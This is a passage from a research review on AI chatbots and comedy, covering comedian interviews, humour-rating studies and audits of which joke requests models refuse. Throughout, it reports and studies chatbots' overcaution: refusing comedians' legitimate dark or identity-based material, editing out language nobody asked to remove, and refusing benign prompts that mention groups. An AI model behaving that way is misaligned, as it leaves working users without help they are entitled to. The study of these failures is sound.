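Others had trouble getting help with sexual material, offensive jokes and dark humour. One comedian said the chatbot had stopped helping with dark material because it seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicide risk. Such a refusal is useless to a working comedian, but the same words could come from someone who is at risk, and a general chatbot has only the words to tell the two apart.

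### Whose monologue the chatbot would write

One participant asked for a comic monologue about Asian women. The chatbot declined, citing its commitment to a "respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant contrasted this with a request for a comedy monologue from the perspective of a white man, which the chatbot wrote.

Mirowski and colleagues treat this as a sign that moderation suppresses material by and about minorities. It may well be, but one request was for material *about* a group and the other for material *from the perspective of* a member, and the chatbot might also have refused to write a monologue about white men. Chatbots also vary in their answers to the same request. Only systematic tests with matched prompts can establish whether the chatbot treated the groups unequally.

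Another comedian said the chatbot took out "the gay language" to make the material more palatable. One couldn't get it to work with the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other words. This participant expected people of colour to run into such limits more often, because those subjects are more likely to matter to them. If so, a filter that applies the same rules to every user could still hinder some groups much more than others.

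When the chatbots did produce the material requested, it could be shallow. One comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, but the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Looser filters wouldn't fix this, because the model needs more information about the community, including what people in it are called. Refusing to joke about a community is a separate problem that calls for a different standard, and a developer could fix either one without fixing the other.

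The comedians also stressed location. One said that what works in Los Angeles won't work in Raleigh, North Carolina, and another said that the comedy they could do in India would be very different from what they could do in Britain. Many regarded missing context and the lack of lived experience as fundamental limits of AI. Missing context looks easier to fix, since a user can type "Raleigh" into the prompt, though this helps only if the model can roughly predict what people there laugh at.

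### How much weight the testimony can bear

Interviews like these can show that a problem exists and why it matters to the people who have it. They revealed that comedians object to the timing of the edit as much as to the edit itself, which a count of refusals would not have shown. But twenty interviews can't show how common a problem is, and for most themes the study reports only that "many" participants agreed.

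The criticism is probably more telling because Mirowski and colleagues recruited comedians who already used AI, whom they expected to be more favourable to it than comedians in general. But working with AI had hurt some of them socially. One said friends had stopped talking to her because she had an AI show. People in that position may want to sound critical in front of other comedians, although the researchers kept everyone anonymous in the published study.

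To keep participants anonymous, the researchers also collected no demographic data. They tried to recruit a diverse group, but nobody can check whether the minority comedians got more refusals than the others. This is a serious gap because the study's main criticism is about unequal treatment.

Before the workshops, the researchers expected complaints about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and bland language, and they wrote questions on all four, including whether AI output should be "allowed to be edgy". The comedians then complained about all four. The researchers acknowledge that leading questions may have biased the answers. The particular incidents, such as the refused monologue, are better evidence than the fact that censorship came up.

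The researchers also worked for the company that made Bard, and the participants knew it. This seems more likely to have softened the participants' criticism than to have prompted it. The researchers' background may have affected the proposed remedies more, since people who build and perform with AI tools tend to conclude that comedians need better AI tools.

Finally, nobody performed the material, so a comedian's belief that a club would have enjoyed the joke the chatbot wouldn't write is an expert guess. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes a way to involve real audiences. In shows by the improv troupe Improbotics, some actors receive a chatbot's lines through headphones, and the troupe studies how audiences perceive the AI. Even this doesn't test the writing alone, because a good actor can make a weak line funny.

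### Which complaints persist with newer models

The comedians in 2023 were discussing models that developers have since replaced. The best evidence on a newer model comes from *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Google DeepMind app that plans a story scene by scene and writes the script. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study. Twenty-five people tried the app, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in three-hour sessions. Most were writers, performers and producers, and two of the 25 were comedians.

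Many participants praised the model's grasp of structure, and one liked some one-liners for a drag queen character so much that they planned to use one. But participants also made the familiar complaint that the writing was bland, calling it "generic" and "corny", and one said that the model didn't understand irony or satire at all.

One of the two comedians, who had ties to Kazakhstan and Britain, wanted a sassy older female character like the Central Asian women they knew. The app kept making her bland, which the comedian attributed to a fear "of offending". When the comedian asked for a Muslim character, the app supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else in the story. Other participants deliberately left characters undescribed, and the app made those characters white. Comedians had described the same shallow treatment of identity in 2023, when they were using a much earlier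 model.

Outright refusals are much less prominent in these comments. The closest case is a writer who wanted an evil mother character and said the app "refused to make it evil". But this was a storytelling app, and most participants weren't comedians testing the limits of taste, so the difference may come from the task rather than a change in the models. The researchers also recruited participants through personal networks and were evaluating their own product.

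The app's design may have added to the blandness. The developers improved it using a language model that scored stories against 63 guidelines, drawn mostly from writing textbooks. Some guidelines rewarded consistency, and the developers concede that the scoring might filter out the absurdities that experienced writers use. One playwright asked for an "absurdity dial". An operator's own idea of quality can thus make a product duller, whatever the underlying model's standard.

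The most useful figures on refusals come from a survey of 45 stand-up comedians in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026). The comedians all belonged to one community that stages shows in Chinese and English, and ranged from newcomers to veterans of more than 300 performances. About 71% used language models to refine and review scripts, and 47% to find topics. Of those who used AI, 31.4% had run into safety refusals (25.7% occasionally and 5.7% frequently). These percentages are consistent with 11 people out of 35, two of whom met refusals frequently.

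Refusals were still happening in 2026, but most of these comedians hadn't encountered one. There is no comparable figure for 2023, so it's unclear whether refusals have become less common. The survey also didn't establish what the comedians had asked for, and some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

The comedians who had met refusals were more eager than the others to increase their use of AI. Cui and colleagues conclude that refusals don't discourage people. But heavy users would be more enthusiastic and more likely to have met a refusal, which would produce the same pattern even if each refusal annoyed them.

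*Jokeasy* (Ge, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, tested a joke-writing tool that searches the web for topical material. The tests were in Chinese, with 13 hobbyists and five experts, three of whom were comedians. The experts liked the tool for drafting and finding topics but insisted that a person should make the final judgement. One comedian complained that the web searches brought up controversial material that users then had to filter out themselves, which is almost the opposite of the complaints from Edinburgh.

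The tool also tried to explain how each piece of material might resonate with the intended audience. Two of the experts found this a handy quick check, and one of them, who considered negative emotions central to stand-up, suggested that the tool highlight them. A third called it only a "rough estimate". As in the other writing sessions, no audience heard the jokes, so the accuracy of these estimates is unknown.

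Some comedians worry more about outsourcing their writing to models than about what models refuse to write. In *Can AI have a role in writing comedy?*, Short (2026), a comedian and lecturer, writes that AI tools are quietly joining the creative process and asks what happens when comedians outsource the thing that makes comedy personal. Fitting a model perfectly to a club's audience would not address this worry, and might make outsourcing more tempting.

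### Let communities set the standard

In the 2024 study, Mirowski and colleagues conclude that alignment for humour should aim at "specific audiences and comedians" instead of a global public. A community would agree on its values and on what language it accepts, and developers would then train or adapt a model to fit. In a simpler version, developers would skip the agreement and train the model only on text and feedback from the community's members, assuming that these already reflect its norms.

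Comic taste seems to be mostly implicit, which would make the simpler version a better fit for comedy. But when members disagree about a joke, someone still has to decide what the model should learn from the disagreement.

Fitting a model to an audience was already technically feasible in 2024, because several companies let customers fine-tune their models, which means training them further on chosen examples. Mirowski and colleagues consider data the main obstacle. Several comedians objected to AI companies training on copyrighted work. One participant complained that the training data contained too few black voices, while another doubted that an AI should be able to replicate a black comedian's voice at all. A community may therefore want a model that understands it but not want to hand over the material needed to train it. The researchers propose giving comedians control over collecting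 and curating the data, and telling them where existing data came from.

It is less clear whose judgment would count. Feedback from comedians would teach a model what comedians find funny, so a model meant for a club's crowd needs a reference group that includes people from that crowd.

Several participants also wanted to control the filters themselves. An adjustable setting would let them do so without any community having to agree on a standard. The researchers recommend such a setting too, along with giving the model more information about who will use the material and where. The setting would help with the unwanted editing but not with the characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi.

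Mirowski and colleagues admit that a global standard prevents some harm and that handing this job to a smaller group is risky. They suggest some form of community accountability, and assume that comedians share a few values, such as not harming or losing the audience. One participant said that artists are responsible for the material they use. These safeguards work tolerably well for people in the room, who can boo or leave, but a comedian can please an audience with jokes that harm people outside it. The researchers set aside comedy that spreads hateful stereotypes by classing it as hate speech, which leaves open who would decide whether a particular joke counts.

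### A model can't join the group

The researchers add an objection of their own. Comedians can get away with offensive language partly because they answer to their audiences and can claim to belong to the group they are joking about. A model can't belong to the group, so members might not accept a reclaimed slur from it even if it handled context perfectly and spoke exactly as they do. One participant imagined an AI attempting this kind of material and called the result "totally not fit for humanity".

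Mirowski and colleagues do not answer the objection. It is weaker for a drafting tool, because the performer says the line, but the performer still has to read a machine's suggestions, good and bad, about their own people.

Another way to avoid the objection is to have the machine joke about itself. For *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five comedians from Hong Kong and mainland China about how they use identity on stage. One, a male kindergarten teacher, has a routine in which he explains that kindergartens need more men, and his boss tells him that he doesn't seem very masculine. Another, a native English speaker, had stopped joking about people's poor English because he had come to see such jokes as bullying.

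Huang and colleagues then built a system that performs as an AI, jokes about being one and aims its other jokes at powerful institutions. An audience of 32 people found it funnier than a baseline GPT agent. The system's instructions also covered joke structure and comic timing, so its AI persona may not be the only reason it was funnier. The approach suits an AI that performs in its own voice, but it does not help a stand-up who wants a joke about their own ethnic group.

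## How much people differ over what is funny or offensive

The comedians could only guess what an audience would accept. Rating studies show the same text to many people and record how much their answers differ. These studies can test whether standards vary by audience, as long as they separate differences between groups from differences within each group.

### Agreeing that something is a joke

In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 short English texts, mostly tweets, for HaHackathon, a competition to build software that detects and rates jokes. Twenty Americans rated each text, five from each of four age bands between 18 and 70. They first said whether the text was meant to be humorous, whether or not they found it funny. If they said yes, they rated how funny it was from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". They also said whether it was generally offensive,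 meaning that it targeted people for belonging to a group or would upset many readers.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.74 for whether a text was a joke, but only 0.12 for how funny it was.

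The ratings also depended far more on who was rating, and perhaps on their mood, than on which joke they were reading. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that jokes had an average score of 2.24 and that the averages varied from joke to joke with a standard deviation of 0.56, which is a variance of about 0.31. The median variance among people rating the same joke was 1.79, nearly six times as large.

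Later studies fit this pattern. In *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026), three raters classified YouTube videos, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.61 on whether a video was humorous and 0.72 on whether the humour was dark. But the raters were the paper's own authors, had trained on shared definitions, and were classifying the videos rather than saying what amused them. For *Why Do We Laugh?* (2025), five people read Japanese text chats and marked where the next speaker would laugh, and they often disagreed. *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, a 2026 review, treats recognising, understanding and appreciating a joke as separate steps. People seem to agree much more in recognising jokes than in appreciating them.

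Raters in HaHackathon agreed more about offence, with an alpha of 0.52. Part of this agreement probably comes from easy cases, since 4,246 of the 10,000 texts offended nobody. Even so, it suggests that a shared minimum standard for offensive content is more realistic than a shared sense of humour.

### What counts as unsafe

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to chatbots. A varied pool of 123 Americans rated 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets. About 60% of the ratings were safe,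 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Safety experts had rated the same conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts were stricter on 30% of the conversations, calling them unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and more lenient on the other 4%.

This supports the suspicion that a company's criteria are more cautious than the public's taste. But a conversation counts as safe by majority even if 45 of the 104 raters objected to it, so the experts may sometimes have agreed with a large minority. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with tone. For example, these rules treat a chatbot's endorsement of a politician as unsafe even if it is polite.

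### Comparing countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers then ranked the models by how often each beat the others.

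The models' rankings varied by participants' region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation may be noise, because the leading models also changed order between random samples of 100 people. The rankings varied by conversation topic as well.

No model pleased a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model won 45% of its four-way comparisons, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the population as a whole did slightly better than when the 100 were representative, but non-white people did worse.

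Participants even disagreed about whether they wanted a model fitted to them. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with answers spread widely above and below that.

PRISM covers values and controversy in English, using models that are now old and whose replies were limited to about 50 words. There is less international evidence on humour itself. *Psychometric Analysis and Cross‐Cultural Comparisons*, published in 2025, cites an earlier finding that Italians enjoyed sexual humour more than Germans did but gave lower funniness ratings overall. It also explains why such gaps are hard to interpret. When researchers compared Italian and English answers to a questionnaire about cheerfulness and seriousness, a one-point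 rise meant the same in both languages, but the same score did not. Similarly, Italians who give a joke a 2 may enjoy it as much as Germans who give it a 3. *Humor in Social Media Health Communication*, a 2026 review, reports that North Americans generally view humour more positively than East Asians do, but this doesn't show which jokes either group likes.

Some newer studies ask people to judge for their culture instead of for themselves. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) asked 268 people from 51 countries whether hand gestures could offend others in their region, and told them not to go by their own reaction. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), raters read five replies that expressed the same idea in different styles and picked the one that best suited the culture they grew up in. These judgments are more useful for fitting a model to its audience, because appropriateness depends on a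 group's approval and not on one person's taste. However, people may report a stereotype of their own country, and their answers don't show who disagrees with it.

Small rater pools add to the problem. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a multilingual test of harmful jokes, relied on seven raters from the Middle East, North Africa and North America, too few to represent those regions. Two of the raters were native Arabic speakers living in English-speaking countries.

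### The same ratings, divided two ways

An invented example shows why it matters who disagrees with whom. Five people from a comedy club and five parents from a school rate one joke from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive). The table shows two possible sets of ratings.

| | Club crowd | School parents | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 (mean 1.2) | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 (mean 4.4) | 2.8 |
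| Case B | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 (mean 2.6) | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 (mean 3.0) | 2.8 |

The pooled mean is 2.8 in both cases, a fairly mild rating. But it describes nobody in case A, where the club finds the joke harmless and the parents find it awful. A model trained on the pooled mean would be wrong about both audiences.

Case B has exactly the same ten ratings, but now people disagree just as much inside each group. For groups of equal size, the total variance splits into two parts:

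*total variance = variance of the group means + average variance within the groups*

The total is 2.76 in both cases, but 2.56 of it (93%) lies between the groups in case A and only 0.04 (about 1%) in case B. Separate standards for the club and the school would therefore remove nearly all of the error in case A and almost none in case B.

### How much of the difference lies between groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for divisions like case A in real ratings by comparing how well members of a group agree with each other and with everyone else:

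*group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with outsiders*

A value of 1 means that the group label is uninformative. To check whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic labels many times and recalculated the value each time.

In one of their datasets, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. The value was 1.31 for North America, 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three were too high to be explained by chance. It was close to 1 for the Indian and Chinese cultural regions, and also for men and for women.

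Regions do differ, but people from the same region agreed only a little more than people from different regions, and agreement was low in both cases. On a scale like Krippendorff's alpha, it was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between North Americans and everyone else.

Among people who rated the DICES conversations for safety, neither age nor gender alone predicted how much they agreed, but some combinations with ethnicity did. White men agreed with each other unusually often, partly because they chose "safe" about three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so a standard fitted to Asian women as a group would have misrepresented many of them.

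Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the HaHackathon joke ratings by age and gender in *Don't Take it Personally*. Men's average funniness rating was higher than women's for 53% of jokes, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap was wider for personal offence, where men's average was higher for only about 41% of jokes. Older people were more easily offended, and offence spoiled a joke more for them than for younger people.

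A few jokes looked more like case A. On a scale from 0 to 5, women gave a joke about blinding children an average offence rating of 2.2, and men gave it 0.17. A joke set outside a gay bar showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.85 from women and 2.4 from men. The researchers picked these examples because the gaps were large. With thousands of jokes and only about ten men and ten women rating each one, some large gaps would appear by chance.

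*Keep joking*, a 2026 study, compared young, middle-aged and elderly people's ratings of six kinds of humour. Age group explained about 14% of the variation in how much people enjoyed the jokes overall, and the rest was within age groups. All three groups liked dark humour less than puns, parody and satire. The study found no clear sign that the generations preferred different kinds of joke, although it had only about 100 participants.

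### From a group to its members

Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. A group may be more easily offended on average even if many of its members are not.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographic information helps software predict individual judgments. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. One version of the software learned only from each person's earlier judgments. A second also had a component for each person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. In a third, the researchers assigned people to these groups at random.

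The real groups worked no better than the random ones. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Demographics may still matter despite this result. The software already had an average of about 22 labels from each person, which may have captured anything that gender or age could have added. A chatbot has no such history for a new user, so a group average might help as a first guess. The researchers also tested one attribute at a time, whereas the DICES results suggest that combinations matter. They expected larger benefits for comments about the groups in question, a category that includes ethnic jokes.

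Wu and Bodhwani conclude from their survey that demographic labels are best used to define a population and check how well a model serves it, rather than to infer what its members think. In the running example of the stand-up, a developer could use ethnicity to check whether the app refuses some comedians more than others, but using it to guess which jokes a user wants would be much riskier.

### Do the models agree with anyone?

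Demographic labels also failed to explain whose sense of humour current models share. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game with deliberately offensive material. Players pick the funniest of ten cards to fill a blank in a sentence. The researchers gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They ran each round twice with the cards in a different order, for a total of 9,894 rounds.

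The models picked the human player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They agreed with each other more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds depending on the pair.

Position bias complicates this result. All five models favoured certain places in the list, whatever card was there. DeepSeek often chose the third card and Grok the last. Some of the mismatches with people therefore reflect position bias rather than different taste in humour. The bias also makes a model inconsistent, and the models repeated their own choice in only 50% to 63% of rounds after the reshuffle. But it can't easily explain why the models agreed with each other. Fettach and colleagues compared one model's choice in the first order with another's in the second, so a shared bias towards the third place would usually have led to different cards.

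Shared preferences for certain subjects are a better explanation. All five models chose bodily humour more often than people did, and all except GPT-5.2 also chose sexual material more often. Cards about politics and society made up 6% to 8% of the models' choices and 14% of people's, while cards about identity made up 3% to 5% of the models' choices and 10% of people's, even though the prompt allowed political incorrectness. A cautious default standard would produce this pattern, but the study can't identify the cause.

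The gap between models and people may also be less serious than it looks. Only one person judged each round, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Always choosing the card most popular in other games matched the player's choice only 19% of the time, which suggests that people's choices are hard to predict. The best model came close to that 19% rate.

Fettach and colleagues checked whether the models matched some groups' choices better than others', comparing players by gender, race, politics, sexual orientation and country. They found no clear differences among 824 players, but the sample was too small to rule out modest ones.

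Agreement among models can also mislead researchers who use them as judges. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) found that no model reliably judged humour by default, but two models given a structured method ranked nine joke-writing systems almost identically. That agreement makes the ranking repeatable, though a particular audience could still rank the systems differently.

### Attitudes, humour styles and communities

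Attitudes can predict ratings much better than demographics. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

Women rated the prejudiced posts as more offensive than men did, and Black raters rated them as more offensive than white raters did, both by about 0.3 standard deviations. Given the make-up of the sample, gender accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in people's average ratings and race for about 1%. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and these scores account for about 26% of the variation.

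The comparison somewhat overstates the role of attitudes, because the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts complained that there was no white history month. People who share a post's view will naturally find it less offensive. In a second study, with 173 raters, 571 posts and one question per attitude, the same link appeared but was weaker.

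Which attitudes mattered also depended on the content. People with traditional values found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). Black and white raters did not differ clearly over the posts in African American English, which surprised the researchers. A developer fitting a model to people's attitudes would therefore need to know which ones matter for each kind of joke, and would have to collect sensitive information to find out.

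Grouping people by humour style is less intrusive than grouping them by demographics. Psychologists distinguish four styles: affiliative humour, which brings people together; self-enhancing humour, which helps people cope; aggressive humour; and self-deprecating humour. Fettach and colleagues suggest that agreement with models might vary more between humour-style groups than between demographic groups, but they did not test this.

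Community membership may predict what people find funny or offensive even better, because people choose their communities. A comedy club's regulars come back partly because they like what they hear there, whereas people aged 26 to 40 are grouped only by age. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these studies compared the regulars of one club with those of another.

An audience's average reaction is also easier to predict than one person's. Suppose two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in how offensive they find a joke, about the size of the gaps that Sap and colleagues found. With one person picked at random from each group, the person from the more easily offended group will give the higher rating about 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With 100 people from each, that group's average will be higher about 98% of the time. This helps a stand-up comedian far more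 than a general chatbot talking to one stranger. But a comedian who can predict the average reaction still knows little about the few people in the room whom the joke might hurt.

### What a rating leaves out

Most of these people read one text after another on a screen, alone and without a performer. *What's in a pun?*, a 2025 study, lists several problems with ratings collected this way. Reading jokes in a series primes raters to expect humour, they aren't in a playful conversation, and they may confuse enjoying a joke with agreeing with it.

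How funny people find a joke also depends on their state of mind. In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, another 2025 study, people rated jokes' funniness at 2.01 on average when they could react freely and 1.60 when they were distracting themselves. The audience's identity had not changed, but the difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, larger than the gender and race gaps in the study by Sap and colleagues.

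Delivery can also change the emotion a joke conveys. For *MultiHuSE* (2026), performers re-recorded existing jokes, and the new version had the same emotional label as the original only 44% of the time. The performers had been invited to try different emotions, so the figure reflects how open a text is to interpretation rather than how often audiences disagree.

*ManzaiSet* (2025) avoids part of the problem by collecting 241 viewers' responses to whole professional performances of manzai, a Japanese form of double-act comedy. Viewers see the performers and their timing as well as hearing the words. But they have no history with the performers, and how people take a joke can depend on their history with the person telling it. The pupil whose classmates can see the screen, for example, may react very differently to a line about their family depending on which classmate reads it out.

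## Tests of what models refuse and what harmful jokes they produce

Ratings show how people judge jokes. To learn how software handles them, researchers audit a filter or model by giving it many prepared texts or requests. They count how often it blocks speech that the relevant audience would accept, which is called over-refusal in a chatbot, and how often it lets harmful humour through.

### Filters that misread dialect and banter

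The earliest evidence concerns toxicity classifiers, software that estimates how offensive a text is. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in the English typical of white Americans. It was also less likely to miss toxic tweets in African American English, passing 1% of them as harmless, compared with 8% for the other dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in all five datasets they examined.

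Crowdworkers contributed to the problem. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked workers whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes". This fell to 33% when the workers knew the dialect, and to 30% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, so the workers may have become more lenient without becoming more accurate.

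Toxicity scores are also misleading for drag queens' playful insults. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, draw on research into "mock impoliteness", which LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility.

### Who is joking about whom

These classifiers were much simpler than today's chatbots, but chatbots also react to the mention of a group. One comedian had noticed that a chatbot refused a monologue about Asian women, while another got one from the perspective of a white man. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested this kind of difference with matched requests. They wrote 80 templates asking for a joke by one kind of person about another, filled them in with 33 identities, and swapped the two roles. If *RR(A→B)* is how often a model refuses a joke by A about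 B, the gap is

*|RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|*

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gap, refusing jokes by wealthy people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. All five models refused jokes by white people about Black people more often than the reverse, by 16 to 44 points. Grok 4 had small gaps for most other pairs.

Whether these gaps are errors depends partly on one's view of punching up and punching down. Kim and colleagues want a model to refuse malicious jokes in both directions, but they accept that a joke's meaning can depend on who tells it. Their templates included both benign and malicious requests, so the overall gap doesn't show how many refusals were unjustified.

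The result most relevant to the running example is that four of the five models refused jokes about a group less often when the speaker belonged to it than when the request named no speaker. This held for all 33 identities. For jokes about Black people, the drop was 21 to 35 points. Grok 4's refusal rate changed much less for most identities. A stand-up who mentions their background may therefore get more help, but so may anybody who pretends to share it. The example requests mostly specify who would tell the joke rather than who is typing, so a user's own claim might have a different effect.

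Naming a group can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 downloadable models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of benign prompts mentioning Jewish people and 12% of those mentioning Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory.

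A group can get less protection when models refuse fewer harmful requests about it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sent three models harmful requests that differed only in the group they targeted. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim, and less often for Americans, Canadians, French people and men. But minorities don't always get more protection, since Al Hasan and Biswas found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people.

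### Has the gap narrowed?

Refusals have fallen in newer versions of some model families, at least on one kind of task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to adopt personas such as a Black person or a Muslim and then rate how offensive a text was. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, Llama 3 8B 23% and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Refusals by the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen also fell, from 17% to zero. A model that almost never refuses can't have much of a gap in refusal rates between groups. In Google's Gemma family, refusals rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13% for the 9B model of the next generation.

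Where models still refused, they did so unequally across personas. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the white persona, and a little over 4% for the personas of a man and an able-bodied person. Mentioning race at all seems to have mattered more than which race was mentioned.

Llama 3.1 8B improved on Llama 2 7B in one test of refusals but not in another. Refusals in the persona test fell from 77% to 6%, but Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal rose slightly, from 6.6% to 8.6%, on a benchmark of statements about demographic groups.

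None of these studies gave the same joke requests to successive generations of the leading chatbots, and the 2026 survey of comedians doesn't show whether refusals affected some groups more than others. The evidence suggests that unnecessary refusals have become rarer in several families of small models, but it doesn't show that the gap in joke requests has closed.

### Do harmful jokes seem funnier?

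A model that refuses less might produce more harmful jokes, and rewarding funniness could make this worse. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models repeatedly complete 10,000 innocuous joke openings, then scored the results for funniness, stereotypes and toxicity. Jokes with stereotypes or toxic content scored 10% to 21% higher for funniness on average than other jokes. The models also became somewhat more stereotypical and toxic when they imitated famous comedians.

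Funniness correlated fairly weakly with stereotypes (about 0.10) and toxicity (about 0.21), and toxicity accounted for only about 4% of the variation in funniness. Plenty of funny jokes were therefore harmless. But if a system generates many jokes and keeps the highest-scoring one, even a weak correlation could lead it to pick harmful jokes regularly.

It is also unclear whose sense of humour the funniness scores reflect. One of the two scorers was trained on votes from Reddit's joke forum, so it represents the taste of one online community, and the other was a language model. The only human check used satirical headlines from an earlier study. Among GPT-4's headlines, 20.5% of those that people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9.1% of those they didn't. These percentages are consistent with 8 headlines out of 39 and 5 out of 55, and a difference that small could easily be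 due to chance.

Cui and colleagues studied making existing text funnier, which is closer to what many comedians use AI for. In their July 2026 benchmark, five recent models added stereotypes and toxicity when they turned bland text into humour. The models had examples of harmful humour to follow, so the benchmark measured what they can pick up from such material rather than how often they would add stereotypes or toxicity to an ordinary comedian's draft.

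They also examined more than 30,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that humorous posts were more often unsafe than other posts. Some of this association may come from how they defined the categories, because one of the unsafe categories was "edgy", and edginess is partly a style of humour.

### Does cleaning up the jokes make them duller?

If harmful content makes jokes funnier, removing it should make them less funny. Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CleanComedy* by filtering large collections of English and Russian jokes. They removed jokes that software classified as toxic, racist, political or insulting, then all jokes about topics such as religion, nationality, disability and divorce. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on what remained, and volunteers rated samples from each source.

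| Source of jokes | English: funniness (1–5) | English: inappropriate | Russian: funniness (1–5) | Russian: inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered collection | 2.72 | 26% | 2.77 | 21% |
| Filtered collection | 2.96 | 11% | 2.84 | 11% |
| Llama trained on filtered jokes | 2.11 | 13% | 1.68 | 4% |
| The same, with further training on ratings | 2.02 | 15% | 1.74 | 3% |
| Meta's ready-made Llama chatbot | 2.65 | 4% | 2.07 | 4% |
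| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 9% | 2.38 | 5% |

Filtering roughly halved the share of jokes that volunteers considered inappropriate, and the filtered jokes scored slightly higher for humour than the unfiltered ones. Removing inappropriate jokes therefore does not explain why the models trained on the filtered jokes were clearly less funny than the collections. In English, the trained models were also both less funny and more inappropriate than the ready-made chatbot.

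Vikhorev and colleagues suggest that the filtered data may be why volunteers found the models' Russian jokes boring. Other possible reasons are that the model was small, that training adjusted only a small part of it, and that the English jokes it learned from were at most 150 characters long. A model can also copy the form of a joke without learning what makes it work. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties and almost none were native English speakers, which could have lowered the scores for English wordplay.

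Most importantly, the researchers didn't train a second model on unfiltered jokes. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the filtering or the training made the models less funny. A fair test would train two identical models, one on filtered jokes and the other on the same number of unfiltered jokes.

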